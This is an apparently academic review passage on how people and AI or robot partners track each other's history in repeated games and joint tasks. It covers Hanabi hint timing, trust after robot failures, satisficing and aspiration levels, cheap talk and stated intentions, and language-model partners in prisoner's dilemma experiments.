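Cheung and Friedman estimated a discount of this kind separately for each player, and so found the mix of long-memory and short-memory players mentioned earlier. The spread matters more to a robot's designer than the average, because a robot that makes one mistake would lose some partners immediately, while others would hardly react.

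But belief learning leaves out much of what people do with a partner's history. Like the learner that ignored its own effect on tit-for-tat, someone who only predicts the partner's next move and chooses the best reply would always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the value of δ. Yet participants in Fudenberg and colleagues' study cooperated 49% to 61% of the time in the noisy games where cooperation could be sustained. They must have considered how their partner would react, or had some other reason to cooperate.

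### Reading a partner's hints in Hanabi

A person and a robot carrying a table share a goal, so cooperative games are a closer comparison than the prisoner's dilemma, in which players' interests partly conflict. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, analyzed the card game Hanabi, in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a token on a hint that points out all the partner's cards of one color or number. The players build shared stacks in order, and the third card that doesn't fit ends the game.

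The researchers wanted to know what predicts which card a person will play. They considered two facts about the timing of hints:

- how many turns ago a hint last pointed to the card, with a maximum of ten, which they also assigned to cards that had never been hinted;
- whether the partner's previous action was a hint that pointed to the card.

Both measure time in turns of the game. Neither measures how many seconds anyone waited.

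Hint timing helped predict people's choices even after the model accounted for each card's chance of failing, estimated only from the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. In 425 games from an online platform, nearly all between two people, each additional turn since a hint lowered the odds that a player would choose the card by about 23%. In a second collection, where 228 people played with AI partners, each additional turn lowered the odds by about 32%. For games that the model had not seen, adding the two timing measures raised the typical probability it gave to the correct card from about 50% to 61% for human pairs, and from 38% to 57% for people with AI partners.

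The time since a hint could matter for reasons other than forgetting, so these figures don't give a rate of forgetting. Partners often hint at a card because it can be played now, and a card hinted long ago may still be in the player's hand because the player already decided not to play it. Whether a card had been hinted on the last turn made no clear difference once the model included the number of turns since the hint. The benefit of the timing measures shrank by more than half when the model also included the number of hints a card had received, its position, and whether it was the newest card.

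People also did much better than they would have by following the latest hint. In the human pairs, 5.3% of the cards they played failed. If they had always played the most recently hinted card on those turns, or the newest one when a hint pointed to several, 26.7% would have failed. If they had played the card least likely to fail according to the literal information, 15.6% would have failed.

Players could beat both simple rules because they know more than the moves of the current game. Experienced players share conventions about what a hint implies, and the platform's community publishes a system of them. The effect is clearest in plays of cards that no hint had pointed to. Based on literal information, 69% of these plays in human pairs were expected to fail, but only 22% did. When people played with AI partners, 72% were expected to fail and 84% did. These plays were only about 5% of each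 collection, and the online players were probably more experienced with conventions than most people. Still, the knowledge that made the difference came from outside the current game, so no window of recent moves would contain it.

### Adapting to a partner's pace

*Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) studies clock time using a simplified version of The Mind, a card game in which two players have to play all their cards in ascending order without seeing each other's cards or communicating. There are no turns. If the last card played was 20, someone holding a 25 should play soon, while someone holding an 80 should wait. If the partner hasn't played yet, that suggests they have no card close to 20.

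In the experiment, 150 people each played with one of five programs, and each pair played 110 cards between them. One kind of program waited in proportion to the gap between its lowest card and the last card played, starting at half a second per number, so it would wait 15 seconds to play a 50 after a 20. Another kind used Bayes' rule to infer from the partner's silence what cards the partner might hold. Yang and colleagues made two versions of each kind, one with a fixed pace and one that adjusted to the person's pace using a running average with λ = 0.3. The fifth program decided at random every second whether to play.

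People got better over the course of a game. The table compares how often each player played too early in the first and last third of their own cards. The partners were programs that adjusted their own pace.

| Player | Partner | Errors in the first third | Errors in the last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Proportional waiting | 18.8% | 12.6% |
| People | Inference from silence | 14.6% | 10.7% |
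| GPT-6 | Proportional waiting | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 | Inference from silence | 10.0% | 7.2% |

The programs' own error rates changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, so the improvement came mainly from the people. GPT-6, one of the AI models that Yang and colleagues tested, made fewer errors than people at every stage but improved less. It also had less room to improve, since it started with about half as many errors as people when the partner used proportional waiting. None of the models improved as consistently across partners as people did.

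Some of the human improvement probably came from practice, because people's success rates rose with all five programs, including the random one, whose timing had no pattern to learn. People also used different strategies with different partners, which is more specific evidence that they adapted. With the random program and the fixed-pace program that waited in proportion to the gap, a constant waiting time described most people best. With the other three, people seemed to make inferences from silence.

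Yang and colleagues did not measure how many past plays people used. But a very short window is hard to reconcile with gradual improvement over a game, because someone who adjusted only to the partner's latest play would be as well adapted after two cards as after a hundred. A running average with a low λ could explain the improvement, and so could a growing record of everything the partner has done. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by having the program change its pace halfway through the game. A person with λ = 0.3 would complete 83% of the adjustment within five of the partner's plays, while a person who averaged over the whole game would still be adjusting many cards later.

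### First impressions and latest failures in machines

Research on machine partners has often asked people how much they trust a system. If trust depended only on the latest outcome, an early failure would soon stop mattering. Desai and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013). People operated a robot whose reliability dropped at different points in a run, and they reported changes in their trust during the run and afterward. Trust changed slowly. Early drops in reliability reduced it during the run, but questionnaires at the end did not detect that loss.

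The timing of a trust questionnaire can affect how recent the causes of trust appear to be. Suppose a robot fails in the second minute of a job, and the person working with it loses trust in it and regains that trust only in the ninth minute. A questionnaire in the tenth minute might show no effect of the failure, even though the person was wary of the robot for most of the job. A designer who relied on that questionnaire would underestimate how long failures affect trust.

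In *Toward Quantifying Trust Dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle measured trust more often, asking 75 people to rate their trust in an automated aid after each of 40 trials. In each trial, people tried to recognize images they had seen before, gave a first answer, received the aid's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Trust rose after the aid was right and fell more sharply after it was wrong. A failure by the aid lowered trust more if the person's final answer was also wrong, and a success raised trust more if the person's first answer had been wrong.

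This trial-by-trial movement looks like recency weighting, but a single λ can't describe it, because failures change trust more than successes do. With separate rates, a failure can affect trust for a long time. Suppose trust runs from 0 to 1 and currently stands at 0.8, and that λ is 0.3 for a failure. One failure brings trust down to 0.56. Restoring it takes three successes if λ is also 0.3 for successes, but eight if λ is 0.1. An agent that assumed its partner remembered only the last three outcomes would expect the failure to be forgotten after three successes.

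People may report more or less trust without changing how much they rely on a machine. The Hanabi games with AI partners show what people did. Two of the three AI partners, Full and Intentional, chose hints by reasoning about how the person would act on them, while the third, Outer, did not. When people played a card immediately after a hint, the play failed 31% of the time if the hint came from Outer and about 8% if it came from either of the others.

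Yet people followed recent hints from all three almost equally often. When they played a card within two turns of a hint, they chose the most recently hinted card 90% of the time with Outer, 93% with Intentional and 94% with Full. They had no obviously better option, so this may not mean that they failed to learn from bad outcomes. With Outer, 34% of the cards people played failed, and the card that looked safest from the literal information would have failed 36% of the time.

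Participants also had little chance to learn about any one partner. The median participant played only two games, and the original experimenters drew the type of AI at random for each game. Two participants made 53% of all the human plays, so the pooled percentages depend heavily on how those two people played.

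## What does settling for "good enough" predict about a partner?

A person who keeps doing a task one way may have forgotten how the alternatives went, or may have stopped looking for a better way because the results are acceptable. The second explanation comes from Simon's work on bounded rationality.

### Taking the first acceptable offer

In the 1955 paper, Simon imagines someone selling a house who considers $15,000 good enough. This price is the seller's aspiration level. Offers come one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. The seller takes the first offer of at least $15,000, even though a later buyer might have paid $25,000. In a 1956 sequel, Simon called this kind of choice satisficing.

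A seller who optimizes may also stop at the first offer above some price. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must accept the third if they refuse the first two. The third offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above $15,000. Waiting on the first day is then worth $16,250 on average, so the seller should refuse any first offer below that. If each extra day cost $500, the acceptance price on the second day would drop to $14,500.

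Simon points out that an optimizing seller needs almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers to set an acceptance price. A satisficing seller starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts the price until an offer is good enough, "without ever making probability calculations". An optimizer who knows the probabilities lowers the price as the deadline approaches, whatever the earlier offers were, while a satisficer lowers it because offers have been disappointing.

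Simon suggested that aspirations rise when people easily find satisfactory options and fall when they don't. People can also respond to disappointment by looking for more options. Simon gave students and friends a business problem with a fixed set of choices whose payoffs depended heavily on an uncertain event. The participants were very reluctant to stay within the set and tried to invent safer alternatives.

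How well satisficing works depends on the options available. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, describes the structure of the environment as one of the most important factors in Simon's theory. When a person shares a task with an AI agent, the agent is part of that environment. It affects how good the result of each of the person's choices is, and therefore whether the person ever looks for a better option.

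### Why a person may never try the better way

In a repeated task, a satisficer keeps an action as long as its payoff reaches the aspiration level A, and otherwise may try another. After each round, the aspiration moves toward the latest payoff:

A ← (1 − λ) · A + λ · payoff

Suppose there are two ways of doing a joint task, with payoffs to the person of 6 and 10, and the robot follows whichever the person chooses. The person starts with the first way and an aspiration of 5. The payoff of 6 is good enough, so they stay with it. Their aspiration rises toward 6 but never passes it, so they never try the second way. A better memory wouldn't help, because every round they could remember used the first way.

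Now suppose the person starts with an aspiration of 8, switches whenever a payoff falls short, and has a λ of 0.5.

| Round | Way chosen | Aspiration before | Payoff | Good enough? | Aspiration after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 8 | 6 | No | 7 |
| 2 | Second | 7 | 10 | Yes | 8.5 |
| 3 | Second | 8.5 | 10 | Yes | 9.25 |

By the end of round three, the person would no longer be satisfied with the first way.

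People may not switch after every disappointment. If the chance of switching is 10% for each point the payoff falls short of their aspiration, they have a 20% chance of switching after the first round. Each further payoff of 6 lowers their aspiration and makes a switch less likely. With a λ of 0.5, they have about a 65% chance of never trying the second way. With a λ of 0.1, their aspiration falls more slowly and the chance is only about 12%.

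### When two satisficers cooperate

How quickly aspirations change is also central to the theory of satisficing in games. In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied two satisficers who repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. The further a payoff falls below a player's aspiration, the more likely the player is to switch actions. Aspirations follow payoffs but occasionally shift at random. If these random shifts are rare enough and aspirations otherwise move slowly enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run.

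This holds even though a player always earns more in a given round by defecting. In the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players have an aspiration of 2 and switch whenever they get less. If Ann defects once while Ben cooperates, Ann is satisfied with 4 and defects again, while Ben is dissatisfied with 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperating, which satisfies them. Compared with cooperating throughout, Ann gained 1 in the first round and lost 2 in the second. *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994) describes the same sequence and notes that it looks like deliberate punishment, although neither player is trying to influence the other.

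If both players have an aspiration of 1 or less, they can defect forever and be satisfied. The random shifts eventually raise both aspirations above 1, and slow adjustment then gives the players time to find mutual cooperation before their aspirations fall again.

The results extend to tasks more like carrying a table. Karandikar and colleagues also cover coordination games, and *Satisficing leads to cooperation in mutual interests games* (1997) considers games in which one outcome is best for everyone. Players in these games will very probably settle on that outcome if they start with high enough aspirations and their behavior varies randomly in certain ways.

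*Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) turns the idea into a program for games with more players and options. Each player divides M units between a private goal and a shared one. A player always gains more by keeping a unit than by contributing it, but the group does best if everyone contributes everything. Payoffs are scaled so that each player gets 1 if everyone cooperates fully and 0 if no one cooperates. The program has access only to its own payoffs. It repeats a choice whose payoff was good enough and otherwise picks one at random.

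In the two-player simulations, aspirations started between 1.5 and 2, so at first even full cooperation wasn't good enough. Both programs chose at random while their aspirations slowly fell, and full cooperation was usually the first outcome to meet both their aspirations. Average payoffs stayed fairly high as the number of options grew, but with ten players and a moderate number of options, they fell toward 0.5, the payoff from random play.

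Other learning programs did worse. Those that learned the value of each action separately mostly ended up contributing nothing. Some programs predicted the other players' choices, but the predictions didn't help because contributing a unit costs the same whatever the others do.

A satisficer also needs some protection against partners who never contribute. Stimpson and Goodrich proved that if its aspiration starts at 0 or above, the program will stop contributing to such partners with a probability of at least

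1 − (M / (M + 1))^T, where T ≥ ln((M − 1)/M) / ln(1 − λ) − 1

Here T is the number of rounds in which contributing nothing is the only choice that satisfies the program. For ten units, the guarantee is about 60% at λ = 0.01 and over 99.99% at λ = 0.001. But the program takes on the order of 1/λ rounds to settle, which is 100 rounds in the first case and 1,000 in the second. A person and a robot may not work together for that long.

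*Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2004) showed that the program can get close to an efficient outcome in most games that aren't purely competitive, with a probability as close to one as the designer likes. The exceptions are mainly games in which one player has an action that always gives a fairly high payoff. Once that player tries it, they have no reason to switch, like the person who settles for 6. The basic program also adapts poorly to change, because its aspirations would have to start high again whenever the game changed. If a third way of doing the task later gave a payoff of 20, a person who had settled on 10 would never find out.

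All these results on cooperation assume that every player is a satisficer, but a designer can ensure this only for the agent, not for the person. Players who lower their standards quickly can also do worse when interests conflict. In simulated bargaining between two satisficers, Napel (2002) found that players did better if they were slow to lower their aspirations and slow to switch.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

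If the aspiration level is fixed and the player always switches after falling short of it, satisficing becomes win-stay, lose-shift. The player needs to remember only their own last move and its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rule is Pavlov, the strategy from the memory-load experiment, if the aspiration level lies between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Other levels produce quite different behavior. *Behavior of the aspiration learner in the repeated PD game* relates aspiration levels to strategies in this way, and the table does the same for the payoffs above.

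| Aspiration | Payoffs that are not good enough | Resulting behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | None | Repeats the first move forever |
| Above 0, up to 1 | 0 | Grim after a cooperative start, otherwise always defects |
| Above 1, up to 3 | 0 and 1 | Win-stay, lose-shift in the form of Pavlov |
| Above 3, up to 4 | 0, 1 and 3 | Never cooperates twice in a row |
| Above 4 | All | Alternates between cooperating and defecting |

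A player who seems to hold a permanent grudge may therefore just have low standards. After a defection they defect too, and every payoff from then on is good enough for them to keep defecting. If aspirations change over time, the same player can also move from one row to another. With a λ of 0.1, three rounds of mutual cooperation raise an aspiration of 0.5 to about 1.18. Mutual defection would then no longer satisfy the player, so they would try cooperating again after a breakdown.

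In the matching game from the first section, win-stay, lose-shift is indistinguishable from copying the robot's last move. Under both rules, the person stays after a match and, after a mismatch, switches to the side the robot just chose. An observer could therefore mistake someone who responds only to payoffs for someone who copies the robot.

The rule fails if both partners use it. When they choose different sides, both switch and end up on different sides again. Karandikar and colleagues' players can escape this cycle because they switch only with some probability, so one will eventually switch while the other stays.

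### Do people have aspiration levels?

Psychologists have long studied learning rules in which people become more likely to repeat an action that satisfied them and less likely to repeat one that didn't. Bendor and colleagues report that such rules have substantial experimental support. They also cite evidence that aspirations change with experience, though more slowly than choices do. But support for a general learning rule doesn't show that people compare each payoff with a threshold.

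The experiments discussed earlier give conflicting evidence about whether people play like Pavlov. Two common strategies, Grim and constant defection, fit a satisficer with an aspiration between 0 and 1, but they also fit people who punish on purpose or expect their partner to defect.

Tit-for-tat, which is also common, doesn't fit a satisficer who cares only about their own payoff. After defecting against a cooperator, a tit-for-tat player goes back to cooperating, even though they just received 4, the highest payoff in the game. A satisficer would switch only if 4 were too low for them, but then every payoff would be too low, and they could not settle into mutual cooperation the way two tit-for-tat players do. People who play tit-for-tat must therefore care about something else, such as fairness or how their partner will respond.

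When people choose alone, some apparent recency effects could come from aspirations. In Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues' experiment with four drifting payoffs, people were more likely to stay with an option when its payoff had risen. An aspiration with a λ near 1 would have this effect, because 70 is good enough after 60 but not after 80. People who expect trends to continue would behave the same way. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig found recency only when people chose when to stop sampling. Satisficing could explain this too, if those people stopped at the first satisfactory run of draws.

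### What an AI agent could observe

An agent has to record a person's reward in each round, as well as their action, to distinguish satisficing from recency. Suppose a person's aspiration is a reward of 5, and the agent can show them the reward they would have received by doing the task the other way. The table compares this person with one who picks whichever way had the higher reward in the latest round, and with one who acts from inertia.

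| Latest payoffs | Satisficer | Person who follows the latest payoffs | Person acting from inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current way 6, other way 10 | Stays | Switches | Usually stays |
| Current way 4, other way 3 | Tries the other way | Stays | Usually stays |

The first situation separates recency from the other two explanations, and the second separates satisficing from inertia. The table's predictions depend on the satisficer ignoring payoffs they didn't receive. But seeing a 10 could raise a person's aspiration level and make them switch, so the second situation is the better test of satisficing.

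An agent that can't show the other payoff could watch how the person responds when the same action yields different payoffs. A satisficer should rarely switch actions while payoffs stay above a certain level, and should start searching when they fall below it. That level may also depend on much older experience. Suppose two people have each just received 6 three times in a row for the same actions, but one had an aspiration of 10 before those rounds and the other had 4. With a λ of 0.1, their aspirations are now about 8.9 and 4.5. Another 6 will disappoint the first person and satisfy the second, but a model that uses only the last three rounds would treat them as identical.

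Satisficing also affects how an agent should interpret a partner who won't change. In the table-carrying task, a satisficer's probability of giving way after a disagreement, α, depends on how badly the disagreement affects them. If the robot compensates for the worse rotation so well that the work still goes acceptably, the person has no reason to try the other one. A low estimate of α may therefore partly reflect the robot's help.

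## Do a partner's words count for more than its latest actions?

A robot that is turning a table with a person, and has pushed against them three times, can also say which way it wants to turn. The person then has two recent pieces of evidence about the robot, its last move and its last message, which may conflict. A partner model that records only the last k moves omits the message.

Economists call a message cheap talk if it binds nobody and sending it doesn't directly change anyone's payoffs. They study whether such messages can carry information at all. This research doesn't measure how far back people look, so it isn't evidence that people rely on recent observations. It matters for partner models because a message is another recent signal, which a person may trust more or less than the partner's last move.

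### When a costless message carries information

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) begins with a job applicant who knows her own ability and an employer who doesn't. If a demanding job would overwhelm her when her ability is low, and an easy job would bore her when it is high, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

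Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed the cases in between. Suppose the applicant's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and she wants the employer to overestimate it by 10 points. She can't credibly state an exact number, because if the employer subtracted 10 points from every claim, she would add another 10.

A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the employer takes "low" to mean an ability between 0 and 30 and "high" to mean one between 30 and 100, and so estimates 15 or 65. An applicant with an ability of 20 would like an estimate of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she truthfully says "low". An applicant with an ability of 40 would like an estimate of 50, so she says "high". Weaker applicants don't exaggerate because saying "high" would raise the estimate too far above the one they want.

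Messages can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. Up to seven categories would be possible if the applicant wanted to exaggerate by only 1 point, but no message would carry any information if the applicant wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

Even when nobody has a reason to lie, a rational employer could ignore everything the applicant says, and then she might as well talk nonsense. Farrell and Rabin consider this implausible between people who share a language. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

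### When to believe a stated intention

Partners in a shared task mostly talk about what they are going to do. Duffy and Feltovich (2002), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, apply two conditions from Farrell and Rabin to such messages:

- A message is self-committing if, once the listener believes it and responds in their own interest, the speaker does best by keeping their word.
- A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

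A message that meets both conditions should be highly credible. The table shows the payoffs in three games that Duffy and Feltovich used. In the stag hunt, cooperating means hunting stags.

| | Stag hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 70 each | 70 each | 70 each |
| Only one cooperates | 10 for the cooperator, 55 for the other | 50 for the cooperator, 80 for the other | 10 for the cooperator, 80 for the other |
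| Both defect | 55 each | 40 each | 40 each |

In the stag hunt, "I'll cooperate" passes both tests. A listener who believes this message will cooperate, and the speaker then gets 70 by cooperating or 55 by defecting. A speaker who plans to defect gets 55 whatever the listener does, and so has nothing to gain by lying.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is neither self-committing nor self-signaling. It is not self-committing because a listener who believes it does best by defecting, and the speaker should then defect too. It is not self-signaling because a speaker who plans to defect also wants the listener to cooperate, since that raises the speaker's payoff from 40 to 80. Messages in Chicken are self-committing but not self-signaling, so they should be more credible than this promise but less credible than messages that are both.

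Small changes in payoffs can affect the result. In the stag hunt described earlier, someone who hunts hares gets 3 if their partner hunts a stag and 2 otherwise, so even a player who plans to hunt hares wants their partner to believe them when they say "stag". Theorists disagree about whether this matters. According to *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007), Farrell thought people should believe any self-committing message about a planned action, while Aumann argued that the message must also be self-signaling to guarantee coordination.

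### Hearing a message or seeing the last move

Duffy and Feltovich compared messages with past actions by having groups of 20 people play each game for ten rounds, with a new partner every round. In one version, the computer picked one member of each pair to send a message about their intended action. In another, it showed one player in each pair what their partner had done in the previous round with somebody else. A control group got no information about their partners.

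In a follow-up with new participants, *Words, Deeds, and Lies* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2006), people saw both the sender's message and the sender's previous action. Some also saw the sender's previous message, so they could check whether the sender had lied to the previous partner. The table shows how often people cooperated in the two studies.

| What one player learned about the other | Stag hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
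|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 54% | 22% |
| Message about this round | 84% | 56% | 40% |
| Last action | 76% | 63% | 40% |
| Message and last action | 78% | 58% | 35% |
| Message, last action and last message | 82% | 60% | 39% |

As the credibility test predicts, messages worked best in the stag hunt. Partners chose the same action in 84% of cases with messages, compared with 67% when one player saw the other's last action and 51% in the control group. Senders' messages in that game matched their next action 89% of the time, while their previous actions matched it 80% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, previous actions matched the next action more often than messages did (72% versus 63%).

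Messages in the prisoner's dilemma still had more effect than the theory predicts. People who promised to cooperate did so about half the time, although they had no financial reason to, and their partners cooperated about half the time in response. When people announced that they would defect, both sides cooperated only about 15% of the time.

A past action can predict the next one even if nobody meant it as a signal. In the prisoner's dilemma control group, where no one could see past actions, people cooperated 37% of the time after cooperating in the previous round and 16% of the time after defecting. A last action therefore helps a receiver predict the next one partly because people tend to repeat themselves or differ in how cooperative they are.

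### When words and deeds conflict

Seeing both a partner's message and its last action didn't improve results over seeing only one, because the two often conflicted. In the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, results were about as good as with one signal when the message and action agreed, but cooperation was no better than with no information when they disagreed.

The rates Duffy and Feltovich published for the follow-up can be used to calculate how often each signal was right in these conflicts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the sender's next action matched their last action 71% of the time and their message only 29% of the time. The last action was right in 57% of the conflicts in the stag hunt and 46% in Chicken, so neither signal was much better in those two games.

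Duffy and Feltovich's own statistical analysis favors words more. It allows for stable differences between senders and compares the two ways a sender's message can conflict with their last action. In all three games, senders were more likely to cooperate when they promised cooperation after defecting than when they announced defection after cooperating. Receivers responded to this difference only in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, about 85% of the conflicts were promises from people who had just defected, and most of those people defected again, so a receiver who ignored such promises would usually have been right.

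How senders had treated their last partner helped to identify which promises were credible. The table covers senders in the prisoner's dilemma who had just defected and now promised to cooperate.

| Sender's message before the last defection | Number of cases | Sender kept the new promise | Receiver cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised to cooperate | 93 | 8% | 17% |
| Announced the defection | 53 | 26% | 43% |

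Someone who had lied last time was therefore much less likely to keep a promise than someone who had defected openly. Receivers seem to have noticed this, but across all combinations of signals, Duffy and Feltovich couldn't establish that the earlier message affected receivers' choices. These two senders would look identical in a window that holds only actions.

Messages can matter even less in other settings where the speaker gains from being believed. Bracht and Feltovich studied a trust game in which an investor relies on an allocator to share the proceeds. Letting investors see the allocator's previous decision raised cooperation substantially, but messages had little effect.

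None of these experiments tests memory. Duffy and Feltovich's experiments displayed only the sender's last action on the screen, so participants did not have to remember it and could not see anything older. The sender was also a new partner each time, whereas a person who has worked with the same robot for an hour can compare its latest message with a much longer record of its actions.

### A program that talks about its strategy

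Machines can also use cheap talk. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) cite a 2018 study by Crandall and colleagues in which preprogrammed phrases roughly doubled how often people and a machine cooperated. The program, S#, was built for repeated games in which the players' interests partly conflict.

S# chooses among a set of ready-made strategies by satisficing, with an aspiration level that follows its payoffs. Many propose a particular way of sharing the payoffs, and some punish a partner who departs from it. At each step, S# selects phrases that describe what its current strategy is doing. It can propose a plan, threaten to punish a deviation, complain about one, and later announce that it forgives the partner.

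S# also responds to messages. If its partner proposes a plan with a high enough payoff, S# chooses only among strategies that fit it. S# takes proposals into account less often if the partner keeps breaking them, and it may stop sending messages to a partner who repeatedly ignores its proposals.

In the main test, people played three repeated games without being told whether their partner was a person or a program. When players couldn't exchange messages, neither pairs of people nor people paired with S# cooperated often. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both kinds of pairs. When S# can't communicate, it chooses moves the same way as its predecessor, so the improvement came from the messages and not from a better way of learning from moves.

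Two copies of S# cooperated more reliably than two people did. People broke some of their promises, and they sometimes stopped cooperating after several successful rounds, which nearly always cost them money. S# usually did what it had proposed, because it derived its messages from the strategy it was about to follow.

### Talking with a language model

Anwar and Georgalos removed two limits of the earlier study by allowing free conversation and telling people that their partner was an AI. Their 234 participants each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted five rounds on average. In each round, both players got 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 points and the cooperator got none.

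In three of the four treatments, the partner was OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, which started each game with no memory of earlier ones. Depending on the treatment, participants couldn't chat with it, chatted once before the game, or chatted before every round. In the fourth treatment, they chatted with another person before every round. The table shows how often participants cooperated and the share who followed each of four common strategies, estimated with the method described earlier.

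| Partner and chat | Cooperation | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 40% | 6% | 9% | 40% |
| AI, one chat before the game | 84% | 2% | 14% | 8% | 56% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 6% | 40% | 0% | 12% |
| Person, chat before every round | 76% | 5% | 15% | 40% | 28% |

One conversation raised cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. In an earlier experiment between people, which Anwar and Georgalos use for comparison, cooperation rose from 26% without chat to 79% with one chat and 90% with a chat before every round. That experiment had the same basic payoffs but sometimes misreported players' moves, so the levels aren't directly comparable. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later conversations to repair cooperation after a defection, and that they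 had little need to do so with the AI, which nearly always opened with cooperation and rarely defected first.

Participants cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with another person, but the difference was borderline and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. There is therefore no sign that people cooperate less with an AI they can talk to than with a human.

The comparisons may partly reflect differences between laboratories, because both treatments that combined an AI partner with chat took place in Lancaster and the other two took place in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos expect no such effect, since both laboratories recruit similar students, but the experiment can't rule one out. A laboratory effect is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap, but it could more easily explain the 8-point gap between AI and human partners.

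The strategy estimates are only weak evidence that people respond to a human partner's last move but cooperate with an AI whatever it does. These strategies differ only after a defection, and when people chatted with the AI before every round, only 16% of rounds followed one. An estimate of 0% for tit-for-tat therefore doesn't mean that nobody would have reacted to a defection by the AI.

People could have kept cooperating after a single chat without remembering the conversation. In the rounds after the first, they cooperated 82% of the time if they had chatted before the game and 46% of the time if they couldn't chat. But the chat also raised cooperation in the first round from 58% to about 92%, and someone who merely copied the AI's last move would then have kept cooperating. To test whether people remember the agreement itself, researchers could have the AI defect once, several rounds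 later, and compare how people respond with and without an earlier promise.

Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants, counting both people and the AI, kept 94% to 98% of their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. In the treatment with a chat before every round, people made only about 14 of the roughly 560 threats, so the result on threats mostly describes GPT-5.2. Its partners had some reason to discount its threats, but a designer can't conclude from this that people bluff.

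### Commands and reasons from a robot

In the table-carrying task, both sides want the table out of the room, so the robot has less reason to mislead its partner than a player in a prisoner's dilemma has. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) gave the robot two kinds of sentences. One is a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", which tells the person how to do the task. The other, "I think I know the best way of doing the task", is meant to explain why the robot is resisting.

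Commands enter the partner model through a second number, compliance, written c. The person's chance of switching to the robot's way depends on what the robot did in the previous step:

- after a push in the other direction, the person switches with probability α, their adaptability;
- after a command, they switch with probability c.

The robot estimates both α and c from the person's reactions. If the person ignores a push, the robot lowers its estimate of α but learns nothing about c, so speaking may still be worthwhile. In a simulation, one partner resisted two pushes and then followed a command. Another ignored both pushes and commands, and the robot gave way.

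Speech isn't quite cheap talk in this model because it takes up a step that the robot could have used to move the table. In the simulation, the better rotation was worth 20 and the other 15, and each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 10%. Suppose the robot can either give in now or make one attempt to change the person's mind and give in if it fails. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is worthwhile if

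0.9 · (20p + 15(1 − p)) > 15

which requires p to be above 1/3. Here p is α if the robot pushes and c if it speaks. With α at 0.2 and c at 0.8, it should speak. If both are below 1/3, it should give in. The actual planner can make several attempts and learn from each, so it may persist with a partner whose responses it is still unsure about.

The model records the last k ways of turning the table, but for speech it records only whether the robot's latest action was a command. If a person ignores a command, thinks about it, and gives way after the next push, the robot will attribute the change to the push rather than the command. It would then overestimate α and underestimate c.

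Explanations don't specify a rotation, so the model treats them as changing a person's adaptability, α. To estimate this effect, Nikolaidis and colleagues measured people's adaptability in one round and had the robot give its explanation at the start of the next. People with an α of at least 0.5 became very adaptable, but some with a low α still refused to switch.

The main experiment had 151 participants, who did the task online by choosing rotations and watching videos of the robot. A follow-up with 52 people tested a more assertive explanation.

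| What the robot could do | People who switched to the better rotation |
|---|---|
| Push only | 60% |
| Push or say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Push or say "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% |
| Push or give a command | 100% |

Commands worked significantly better than pushing alone or the first explanation, and people trusted the commanding robot about as much as the silent one. The increases from 60% to 79% and from 79% to 90% were not statistically significant. Nikolaidis and colleagues also couldn't show that people trusted the robot with the first explanation as much as the silent one. These figures compare complete plans rather than single sentences, and some people switched after the first push without ever hearing the robot speak.

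Many participants didn't believe the explanations. One wrote that the robot "thinks that he knows better than me", and another that it was wrong and therefore not trustworthy. Farrell and Rabin's question about why a speaker would want to be believed suggests a reason. A robot that merely preferred its own rotation would give the same explanation, and the participants had no way to check it. A command doesn't depend on such an explanation, because once the person follows it, the robot does best by turning the table the same way.

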